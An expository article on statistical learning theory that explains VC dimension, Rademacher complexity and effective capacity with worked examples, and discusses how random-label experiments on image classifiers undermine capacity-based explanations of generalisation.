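# Effective capacity of learning algorithms, and why capacity measures that ignore the data fail to explain generalisation

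## Generalisation and the classical measures of capacity

A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and returns a hypothesis, which is a function from inputs to predictions. It generalises well if the hypothesis predicts about as accurately on new examples as on the training examples. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when this happens. Theorists have traditionally tried to explain it by the capacity of the set of available hypotheses, which is roughly how many different patterns of labels those hypotheses can produce. If the capacity is small relative to the number of training examples, a theorem limits how far performance can drop on new data. Large neural networks have so much capacity that these theorems give no useful limit, yet they often predict well on new data. One response was to consider the algorithm's effective capacity, which counts only the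 hypotheses that training can reach, but experiments with random labels showed that this smaller set also has very high capacity.

### Training error and true error

In binary classification, the simplest case, every input $x$ has a label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A training sample $S$ consists of $m$ such pairs, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$. The theory assumes that these pairs, and all the pairs the hypothesis will meet later, are independent draws from a single probability distribution $D$, which the learner does not know. A hypothesis $h$ then has two error rates. In the notation of Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), they are

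$$L_D(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y],\qquad L_S(h)=\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } h(x_i)\neq y_i}{m}.$$

The true error $L_D(h)$ is the probability of a mistake on a new example, and the training error $L_S(h)$ is the fraction of mistakes on the sample. The generalisation gap is $L_D(h)-L_S(h)$, though many theorems bound its absolute value.

The assumption that training and test data come from a single distribution matters. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of blood oxygen, which is lower in people who live at high altitude. A diagnostic rule learned in a coastal hospital could fail in a mountain city for that reason alone, and no limit on capacity would prevent it.

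Suppose first that somebody fixes $h$ before drawing the sample. The training error is then an average of $m$ independent outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\ge\epsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a discrepancy of 0.05 or more is at most about 1.3 per cent. A held-out test set relies on this bound, which applies because the hypothesis does not change once testing begins.

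Because a learning algorithm picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample, the inequality no longer applies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example of how far the training error can then fall below the true error. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label $-1$ below 0.5 and $+1$ from 0.5 upwards. The hypothesis repeats the training labels on the training inputs and answers $+1$ everywhere else, so it makes no training mistakes. But a new input almost never coincides with a training input, so the hypothesis is wrong on almost every new input below 0.5, and its true error is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

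Noise in the labels produces a milder version of the same failure. Suppose every input has label $+1$ with probability 0.9 and $-1$ with probability 0.1. The best possible rule always answers $+1$ and errs 10 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training input, so it reproduces the training sample perfectly, including the one label in ten that is noise. It errs on a new example when the copied label and the new label disagree, which happens with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$ however large the training sample is. A majority vote among the 100 nearest examples is less flexible and cannot follow individual noisy labels, so its error is close to 10 per cent.

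### Uniform convergence

The classical remedy is to demand a small gap for every hypothesis in the class $H$ at once, so that it no longer matters which one the algorithm picks. Formally, $H$ has the uniform convergence property if, for every accuracy $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size from which onwards, whatever the distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for all } h\in H\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

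Consider an algorithm that minimises training error over such a class $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hypothesis it returns has a true error at most $\epsilon$ above its training error. That training error is no higher than the training error of the best hypothesis in $H$, meaning the one with the lowest true error, which in turn is at most $\epsilon$ above that hypothesis's true error. The returned hypothesis therefore has a true error within $2\epsilon$ of the lowest in $H$, though even the lowest may be high. If $H$ contains only one hypothesis, for example, the algorithm cannot overfit, but it returns that hypothesis whatever the data.

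For a finite class of $N$ hypotheses, uniform convergence follows because the probability that at least one hypothesis has a gap of $\epsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most $2Ne^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.05$, this bound is 13.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With 5,000 examples, the bound falls below one in ten million.

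Most classes of interest are infinite, but on $m$ inputs even an infinite class can produce at most $2^m$ different labellings. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded the theory, compared the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so only the hypotheses' behaviour on these $2m$ points matters. Let the growth function $\Pi_H(m)$ be the largest number of distinct labellings that $H$ produces on any $m$ inputs. The probability that some hypothesis has a gap above $\epsilon$ is then at most $4\,\Pi_H(2m)\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/8}$, in the version that the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives. For fixed $\epsilon$, this bound tends to zero as $m$ grows if $\Pi_H$ grows only as a polynomial in $m$, but it always exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, if $\Pi_H(m)=2^m$ for every $m$.

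### VC dimension

A class shatters a set of $k$ inputs if, for each of the $2^k$ ways of labelling them, it contains a hypothesis that produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest. For the VC dimension to be at least $k$, the class needs to shatter only one set of $k$ inputs, not every set of that size.

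A threshold rule on a line assigns $-1$ to inputs below some cut-off and $+1$ to inputs at or above it. On four inputs $x_1<x_2<x_3<x_4$, threshold rules produce five of the sixteen possible labellings, depending on the cut-off ($----$, $---+$, $--++$, $-+++$ and $++++$). The class shatters one point, because a threshold rule can give a single input either label. It cannot shatter two, because no rule gives the smaller input a plus and the larger a minus, so its VC dimension is 1. The class of all sixteen labellings shatters the four inputs and has VC dimension 4.

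The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which several mathematicians found independently, bounds the growth function in terms of the VC dimension $d$: $\Pi_H(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$. For threshold rules on four points the sum is $1+4=5$, which matches the count above. Once the sample is larger than $d$, the number of labellings grows at most as a polynomial of degree $d$, rather than doubling with each new example.

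This leads to the standard VC bound, here in the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, use. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $m$ training examples, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $C$ is a fixed numerical constant. Four times as much data halves the right-hand side. Apart from the constant, no better bound on the gap exists among those that depend on the class alone. There is also a converse, which Sterkenburg and others call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning: a class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

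An algorithm can still generalise when its hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension. Uniform convergence concerns the worst hypothesis in the class, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf report the common criticism that natural classifiers do not tend to pick the worst one. For example, no class of finite VC dimension contains all the rules that nearest-neighbour voting may return as the sample grows. Yet Charles Stone proved in 1977 that its error approaches the best possible for every distribution if the number of voters increases without limit but more slowly than the sample size.

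The VC dimension of a class of rules can differ from its number of adjustable parameters. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the two are equal, at $n+1$, for rules that divide $n$-dimensional space with a flat boundary, and then gives an example where they differ. The rules that answer $+1$ when $\sin(ax)\ge 0$ and $-1$ otherwise have one parameter, $a$, and infinite VC dimension.

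A large $a$ makes the wave oscillate fast enough that the sign at each input can be set independently. Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the labels to match are $-,+,-,+$. The inputs labelled $-$ have reciprocals 10 and 1,000. Adding 1 to the sum of these reciprocals and multiplying by $\pi$ gives $a=\pi(1+10+1000)=1011\pi$. The four values of $ax$ are then $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$, $1.011\pi$ and $0.1011\pi$. Subtracting multiples of $2\pi$ leaves $1.1\pi$, $0.11\pi$, $1.011\pi$ and $0.1011\pi$, where the sine is negative, positive, negative and positive, matching the labels. The same method works for any labels and any number of inputs at successive powers of one tenth, so the class shatters sets of every size.

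Whether a sine can produce every labelling depends on the inputs. On the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of $a$ gives $\sin(ax)$ the signs $-,-,+,-$, so Sterkenburg's statement that a suitable sine can separate any finite labelled set is slightly too strong. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) gives a general sufficient condition. If the inputs are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients equals zero unless every coefficient is zero, then $\sin(ax)$ can come as close as desired to any values between $-1$ and 1 at those inputs, and so can take any signs.

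A parameter count can also overstate capacity. Writing the cut-off of a threshold rule as the sum of a hundred parameters leaves the set of rules unchanged, so its VC dimension is still 1.

### Rademacher complexity

Shattering is all or nothing, since a class either produces every labelling of a set or it does not. Rademacher complexity is a matter of degree. Toss a fair coin for each input to obtain random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and find the hypothesis in $H$ that agrees with them best. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average score of that best hypothesis over all possible tosses:

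$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb E_\sigma$ is the average over the signs and $\sup$ is the largest value over the class. Each product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is $+1$ if the hypothesis matches the sign and $-1$ if it doesn't, so a hypothesis that matches every sign scores 1 and one that matches half of them scores 0.

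On the four ordered inputs there are sixteen equally likely sign patterns. Threshold rules reproduce five of them exactly and score 1. For nine more, the best threshold rule is wrong in one place and scores $(3-1)/4=1/2$. The two that remain, $++--$ and $+-+-$, differ from every threshold labelling in at least two places, and the best score is 0. The average is

$$\frac{5\times1+9\times\tfrac12+2\times0}{16}=\frac{19}{32}\approx0.59.$$

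The class of all sixteen labellings matches every pattern, so its complexity is 1, the highest possible value. These figures depend on the convention used. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) doubles the average and takes the absolute value of the sum, which gives the two classes complexities of 1.5 and 2.

The corresponding bound, again from *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $h$ in $H$:

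$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ and $\delta$ have the same meaning as in the VC bound, and the last term covers the risk of an unrepresentative sample. The proof links success at matching coin tosses to error on real labels by again using a second, imaginary sample from $D$. The true error is the expected error on that second sample, so the class's largest gap between true and training error is, on average, no bigger than the largest difference between the two samples' errors. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their $i$-th examples changes nothing on average, but it flips the sign of the $i$-th term in the difference. We can therefore multiply every term by a random sign, which gives a measure of how well the hypotheses' errors can line up with random signs.

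The real labels drop out at the last step. The error of $h$ on an example is $(1-y_i h(x_i))/2$, so each $\sigma_i$ now multiplies $y_i h(x_i)$. Since $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so is $\sigma_i y_i$ for any fixed label $y_i$. The expression therefore has the same average whether the labels are correct, wrong or arbitrary.

With only four examples, the bound is vacuous for both classes, because the last term alone exceeds 2 at $\delta=0.05$. The bound becomes useful for the threshold rules as the sample grows. They produce $m+1$ labellings on $m$ distinct inputs, so by Massart's lemma their complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(m+1)/m}$. At 10,000 examples this is 0.043 and the last term is 0.041, so the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 0.084. A class that contains every labelling of the 10,000 inputs still has complexity 1, so its bound is vacuous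 and even random guessing, with a true error of 1/2, would satisfy it.

### What enters each measure

The VC dimension depends only on the class $H$ and can be computed without data, so the VC bound holds for every distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf count this as an advantage but also as a weakness, because a bound that covers the worst-case distribution is often loose for the one at hand.

Rademacher complexity depends on both the hypothesis class and the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$. If the four inputs in the example all coincide, a hypothesis must give them all the same label, so the only possible labellings are $++++$ and $----$. The complexity of the threshold rules then falls from 19/32 to 3/8, and the complexity of the class of all sixteen labellings falls from 1 to 3/8. The two classes are equally rich on this sample, although their VC dimensions are still 1 and 4.

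Bartlett and Mendelson describe Rademacher complexities as "data-dependent estimates", and Valle-Pérez and Louis likewise class Rademacher bounds as data-dependent and VC bounds as data-independent. In both cases, "data" means only the inputs. Valle-Pérez and Louis observe that, for a fixed distribution of inputs, the Rademacher term cannot reflect how complicated the relation between inputs and labels is. A measure is dataset-independent here if its value does not change with the labels on which the algorithm trains, so both classical measures are dataset-independent. Two training sets with the same photographs and entirely different captions have the same VC dimension and the same Rademacher complexity, so their bounds can differ only in the training error.

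Both definitions also leave out the training procedure. They depend on the whole of $H$, including hypotheses that the algorithm would never return. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that an optimiser may only reach part of the class, in which case the effective capacity may be smaller than the capacity of the whole class.

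## Defining capacity by what training can reach

If an optimiser reaches only part of a class, it is natural to measure the capacity of that part alone. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave this idea a formal definition. They start from a model's representational capacity, the set of hypotheses that it can express with some setting of its parameters. The effective capacity of a learning algorithm $\mathcal A$ is the set of hypotheses that it can reach on at least one dataset:

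$$\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)=\{\,h : \text{there is a dataset } S \text{ with } h\in\mathcal A(S)\,\}.$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $S$ is a labelled dataset, and $\mathcal A(S)$ is the set of hypotheses that training on $S$ can produce. A hypothesis is in the effective capacity if training on at least one dataset can produce it, and that dataset need not resemble the data the algorithm will be used on.

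The algorithm $\mathcal A$ includes both the model and the training procedure. Arpit and colleagues give the example of training LeNet, an early neural network for recognising handwritten digits, for 100 epochs by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.01. SGD repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on a few examples at a time, the learning rate scales each adjustment, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. All of this counts as one algorithm because each part can affect which hypothesis training produces. LeNet trained for 200 epochs, or with a learning rate of 0.1, is a different algorithm and may have a different effective capacity. A fuller specification, such as the one in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), also includes the batch size, the regularisation and the rule for choosing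 which saved version of the network to keep.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) treats a learning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset and returns a single learned function. But training a network usually involves random initial parameters and a random order of examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different hypotheses. This is why $\mathcal A(S)$ is a set. If a programmer fixes all the random choices in advance, the set has one member. The set doesn't include probabilities, so a hypothesis produced by one run in a billion is as much a member as one produced by nearly every run.

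### Origins of the idea

The idea that training might not use all of a network's capacity is much older than the definition. In *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, Wang, Venkatesh and Judd (1993) showed that a simple type of network trained by gradient descent generalises better if training stops at a certain point before the training error reaches its minimum. They also introduced the "effective size" of a machine. In *On the Effective VC Dimension*, Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994) described a capacity measure that depended on both the algorithm and the data. It gave a much tighter bound than the usual VC bound, though on a different quantity, the difference in error between a training set and a particular test set.

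Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, distinguished the two capacities in words. A network's size and structure limit what it can represent, but the learning algorithm may not reach that limit. They also explained why gradient training might favour simple hypotheses. A network that starts with small weights first computes a nearly constant function, then a nearly linear one, and then increasingly nonlinear ones. If training stops once the error is low enough, it is more likely to stop at a simple solution than at a complicated one with the same error.

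The textbook by Goodfellow and co-authors used the term "effective capacity". According to *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, a poster by Krueger, Ballas and other members of Arpit's group, the textbook explains that effective capacity is what remains of representational capacity once the learning algorithm and regularisation have limited it. It suggests the learning rate multiplied by the number of iterations as a measure, and warns that effective capacity is hard to understand without a better theory of optimisation in networks.

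Some of the evidence that size is the wrong measure of capacity comes from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), varying the number of hidden units and using no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to bring the training error to zero. With images of 100 pixels and ten possible answers, such a network has $32\times(100+10)=3520$ weights, for 50,000 training examples. As more units were added, the test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. If the number of weights controlled capacity, the extra units should have made the test error worse, since they could no longer improve the fit to the training data.

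Neyshabur and co-authors tested whether the larger networks did better only because they could better represent the true rule. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label to match its predictions, so that a network of that size could represent the rule exactly. Larger networks still had lower test error, even when 5 per cent of these labels were replaced with random ones. They concluded that most of the parameter settings with zero training error would generalise very badly in a large network, and that optimisation must be steering towards unusually simple ones. They suspected that the relevant kind of simplicity was small weights, but did not establish this.

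Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, credited that work with raising the question of what limits capacity if size does not. Their main experimental section, headed "effective capacity", reports that networks can fit random labels, but the paper does not define the term. Arpit and colleagues defined it the following year, partly to dispute what those experiments implied about real data.

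### A set, its size and a number of samples

This history has left the term with more than one meaning. In the formal definition, effective capacity is a set of hypotheses. Zhang and co-authors treat it as an amount when they write that it is "sufficient for memorizing the entire data set". Arpit and colleagues do the same when they write that it may be too large for traditional theory, or that longer training can increase it. Turning the set into an amount requires a measure of its size. Counting its members rarely helps, because even the set of threshold rules on a line is infinite.

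The third meaning is the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure, which is the largest number of samples from a given distribution that the procedure can fit with near-zero training error. EMC can change when the distribution changes, even if only the labels change, whereas $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ is defined without reference to a distribution. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) uses "effective model complexity" differently, as the name for one of two broad categories of research. The other category is expressive capacity.

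If training fits one random labelling of 50,000 images, the hypothesis it returns belongs to the set of hypotheses that training can reach, and the procedure can fit 50,000 samples of that kind. This result does not directly give the VC dimension of the set, which is the size of the largest collection of inputs that training can label in every possible way.

### Fixing the initialisation

Random initialisation can make the set in Arpit's definition very large for reasons unrelated to learning. An algorithm that draws a network's weights from a normal distribution and returns the network untrained could return any setting of the weights, so its effective capacity is the network's whole representational capacity. The network will probably predict badly, but its weights do not depend on the training sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality its training error is likely to be close to its true error,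 as it is for any hypothesis fixed in advance.

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, avoids this problem by fixing the initial weights. In that thesis, effective capacity is a set of parameter settings, written

$$\mathcal F_{m,\delta}[D,(Z,C),\mathcal A],$$

where $Z$ and $C$ are the initial weights and biases, the biases being constants that the network adds within each layer. The requirement is that, with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ examples from the distribution $D$, training from that starting point to zero loss ends somewhere in the set. For the algorithm that returns its initial network, the set needs only one member. The definition also fixes the distribution, which is a separate restriction with its own consequences for generalisation bounds. Since its members are parameter settings, two settings that compute the same function count separately.

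Many sets meet the requirement, because adding members to a suitable set leaves it suitable, so the aim is to find one that is as small as possible. Nagarajan looked for one by measuring the distance between the initial and final parameters. In networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance mostly stayed the same or fell as the layers became wider, though it occasionally rose slightly in very wide networks. Random starting points, however, lie farther apart in wider networks. The final parameters reached from one starting point can therefore lie close together even though those reached from all starting points are widely scattered.

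The effect of the initial weights depends on the rest of the training procedure. Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of its random initial weights. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the network exceeded 99.5 per cent training accuracy at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left this spread almost unchanged. The spread was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and it disappeared with a well-tuned version of SGD. Networks with equal accuracy may still compute different functions, so even the tuned procedure might reach different sets of functions from different starting points.

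These results also suggest that the textbook's measure could give the same score to two procedures that differ considerably in what they reach. Das and colleagues propose that plain SGD loses the influence of its initial scale at a rate governed by the sum of the squared learning rates, divided by the batch size. Doubling the learning rate and halving the number of iterations doubles this sum but leaves the textbook's product unchanged.

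### Effective capacity and the classical measures

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are numbers that describe a set of hypotheses, whereas effective capacity, $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$, is itself such a set. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) also raises the objection that VC dimension ignores the learning algorithm. This is true when VC dimension is computed for everything the model can express, but not when it is computed for $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$, which depends on the algorithm.

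The algorithm can return only hypotheses that its model can express, so $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ lies inside the representational class $H$. $H$ therefore shatters every set of inputs that $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ shatters, so the VC dimension of $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ is at most that of $H$. Its Rademacher complexity on given inputs is also no higher, because having fewer hypotheses cannot improve the best match to a random set of signs. A uniform convergence bound over $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ covers everything the algorithm can return and may be tighter than a bound over $H$. Such a bound is hard to use in practice because nobody knows how to list the hypotheses that a large network can reach.

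Neyshabur and co-authors cite theoretical results which suggest that the gap between what a network can express and what training can reach can be large. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is probably no efficient algorithm that guarantees an error below 1/2, even when a small network with one hidden layer would predict every label correctly. This does not show that the correct network lies outside $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$, because training may fail to find that network from data it labelled but still reach it from another dataset.

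Changing the training procedure can change the set of hypotheses that training can reach, even if the model stays the same. Arpit and colleagues say that longer training increases effective capacity. This must be true if the algorithm may stop at any time up to a limit, because raising the limit keeps all the old stopping points. There is no such guarantee if the algorithm always runs for exactly 200 epochs, because it may be unable to finish at a hypothesis it passes through at epoch 100. *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms* makes the dependence on time explicit by defining a separate capacity for an algorithm after each training step.

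Regularisation is less straightforward. The textbook distinguishes between excluding a hypothesis and merely preferring others to it, and describes exclusion as an infinitely strong preference. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, expresses a finite preference. Take the rule $h(x)=wx$, where the only parameter is the slope $w$. Given one training example $(x,y)$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda>0$, the algorithm minimises

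$$(wx-y)^2+\lambda w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}.$$

The algorithm returns any chosen slope $w^*$ when trained on the input $x=1$ with the label $y=(1+\lambda)w^*$. Training can therefore reach every slope, however strong the penalty, so weight decay removes no hypotheses from the effective capacity. It only changes how much evidence the algorithm needs before it returns a steep line.

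Restricting labels to values between $-1$ and 1 limits the slopes the algorithm can reach. The steepest is $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, which the algorithm returns for $x=\sqrt\lambda$ and $y=1$, and adding more examples cannot produce a steeper one. With $\lambda=0.25$, the algorithm reaches exactly the slopes from $-1$ to 1. So the set of reachable slopes depends on which datasets count as possible, which the formal definition leaves open.

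### Three learners on four points

A small invented example with four inputs, $x_1<x_2<x_3<x_4$, shows what effective capacity leaves out. A hypothesis labels each input $+$ or $-$, so there are sixteen hypotheses. A dataset gives the labels of some or all of the inputs.

The threshold learner returns the threshold rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, choosing the lowest cut-off if there is a tie. It can return only the five threshold labellings, in which every minus comes before every plus, and it returns each one when trained on that labelling.

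The lookup table returns the training label for each input in the training data and $+$ for every other input. When the training data include all four inputs, it returns whatever labels they have, so it reaches all sixteen hypotheses.

The combined learner first checks whether any threshold rule fits the training data. If one does, it labels inputs $-$ up to the largest input with a $-$ in the training data and $+$ above that, or $+$ everywhere if there is no $-$. If no threshold rule fits, it behaves like the lookup table. It also reaches all sixteen hypotheses. It reaches the five threshold labellings when a threshold fits, and the other eleven when it sees all four inputs and no threshold fits.

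Now suppose that the true labels follow a threshold rule and the training data may cover only some of the inputs. The combined learner always finds a threshold rule that fits, so it returns only the five threshold labellings. The lookup table can still return all sixteen. For instance, if the true labels are $----$ and the table is trained on only $x_1$ and $x_3$, it returns $-+-+$.

| Learner | Hypotheses reached on any dataset | VC dimension of that set | Rademacher complexity of that set | Hypotheses reached on threshold data |
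|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold learner | 5 | 1 | 19/32 | 5 |
| Lookup table | 16 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Combined learner | 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The last column affects prediction. If the true labels are $--++$ and the training data contain only $x_2$ and $x_3$, the lookup table and the combined learner both fit these two examples perfectly. But the lookup table returns $+-++$, which is wrong on $x_1$, while the combined learner returns $--++$, which is right everywhere. Their effective capacities are identical, so any bound that depends on effective capacity alone is the same for both.

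The reason is that the definition includes any labelling the learner returns for "some dataset". The eleven other labellings are in the combined learner's effective capacity because it returns them for datasets that no threshold rule could have produced. They remain in the set when the learner trains on threshold data, although it never returns them for such data. $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ therefore depends on the training procedure but not on the dataset the algorithm actually receives.

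Arpit and colleagues concluded that capacity needs a data-dependent account, and Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) later redefined effective capacity along those lines in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. They imagine training two identical networks by the same procedure, one on images of the digits 0 and 6 and the other on images of 0, 6 and 7. The second has seen straight lines, so it is better equipped to represent a 1, and Lee and colleagues say it has the higher effective capacity. Under Arpit's definition, the two have the same effective capacity because the same algorithm produced them. The newer definition describes the features that one trained network has acquired, which suits Lee and colleagues' purpose of detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it no longer describes the set of hypotheses from which training selects.

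## Random-label experiments and the argument they support

Nobody can list all the hypotheses that a large network can reach, but it is easy to test whether training can reach a particular kind. To test for hypotheses that match meaningless labels, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on ordinary data, then trained them again on a copy with random labels in place of the true ones. If training could reach only a small set of simple hypotheses, it should have left a high error on the copy. Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

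### The experiments

The smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no such structure built in, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet they trained the full-sized Inception V3.

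They prepared six versions of the data:

- the original images and labels
- partially corrupted labels, where each label has probability $p$ of being swapped for a random class
- random labels throughout
- shuffled pixels, with one rearrangement of the pixels applied to every image
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image
- Gaussian images, made of random noise with the same mean and variance as the real images.

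The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could learn them by repetition. The optimiser was SGD with momentum, and its settings were the same for random labels as for true ones. The main runs used no weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or data augmentation (which trains on altered copies of the images). These are the results on CIFAR-10, as percentages:

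| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

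With ten classes, random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, so the networks trained on random labels predicted no better than chance. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy and 0.11 per cent test accuracy with random labels. With true labels, it reached 99.53 and 59.80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the settings for random labels and thought that some tuning would probably raise training accuracy on them to 100 per cent.

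The networks also fitted the shuffled, random and Gaussian images. With partially corrupted labels, they fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent. They were therefore using whatever signal remained in the labels while also fitting the noise.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with 20 convolutional networks for each of three conditions (true labels, random labels and random pixels), changing only the initial weights within each group. The networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they grew more confident but disagreed more, and their predictions for a given image were spread evenly over the classes. Training on a single random labelling can therefore produce many different hypotheses. Attri and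 Guth also found that networks could fit random labels only if they were wide enough. The width needed grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so doubling the dataset required a network about 1.3 times as wide.

### Representing a labelling and reaching it

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2m+k$ weights can produce any labels on $m$ distinct inputs of $k$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each input has its own hidden unit, which outputs zero up to a threshold just below that input and then rises in a straight line. Only the first unit is active at the smallest input, so its output weight can be set to give the right label there. The second unit becomes active at the next input, where its weight can correct the total, and the remaining weights are set in the same way.

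For example, suppose the projected inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are $+1,-1,+1$. The output weights are then 2, $-8$ and 16. At the input 3, the network computes $2\times2.5-8\times1.5+16\times0.5=1$, which matches its label.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours. For images of this size, the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network they trained. But the construction needs a hidden layer of 50,000 units, so it does not apply directly to a network with 512. It also does not show that SGD will find suitable weights. The experiments show that, for the labellings the networks fitted, suitable weights exist and SGD can find them.

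### The same-bound argument

Two training runs of the small Inception network on CIFAR-10 use the same algorithm, images and number of examples, and differ only in their labels. If a theorem bounds the generalisation gap by a value $B$ calculated only from what the runs share, then $B$ is the same for both.

In the random-label run, every label is an independent draw from ten equally likely classes, so every hypothesis has a true error of 0.90. The training error was zero, so the gap was 0.90. If the theorem holds for random labels, $B$ must be at least 0.90.

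$B$ is therefore at least 0.90 for the true labels too, although the measured gap there was only 0.1425. Since the training error was again zero, the theorem guarantees only that the true error is at most $B$, which random guessing would also achieve. The bound is correct but vacuous, so it cannot explain why the gap was so small.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that a measure with the same value on natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation, because it fails to distinguish data that allow generalisation from data that do not.

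Effective capacity was supposed to avoid this problem by excluding hypotheses that training never reaches. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it does not. If the reachable set had low capacity, training error would be close to true error even on random labels. True error there is 0.90, so training error would also have to be high, but it was zero.

The argument also applies when the labels are only partly random. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that if noise makes even the best possible rule err with probability $q$, a hypothesis with zero training error has a gap of at least $q$ between its true and training error, however many examples there are. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule had zero training error but a true error of 0.18 under 10 per cent noise.

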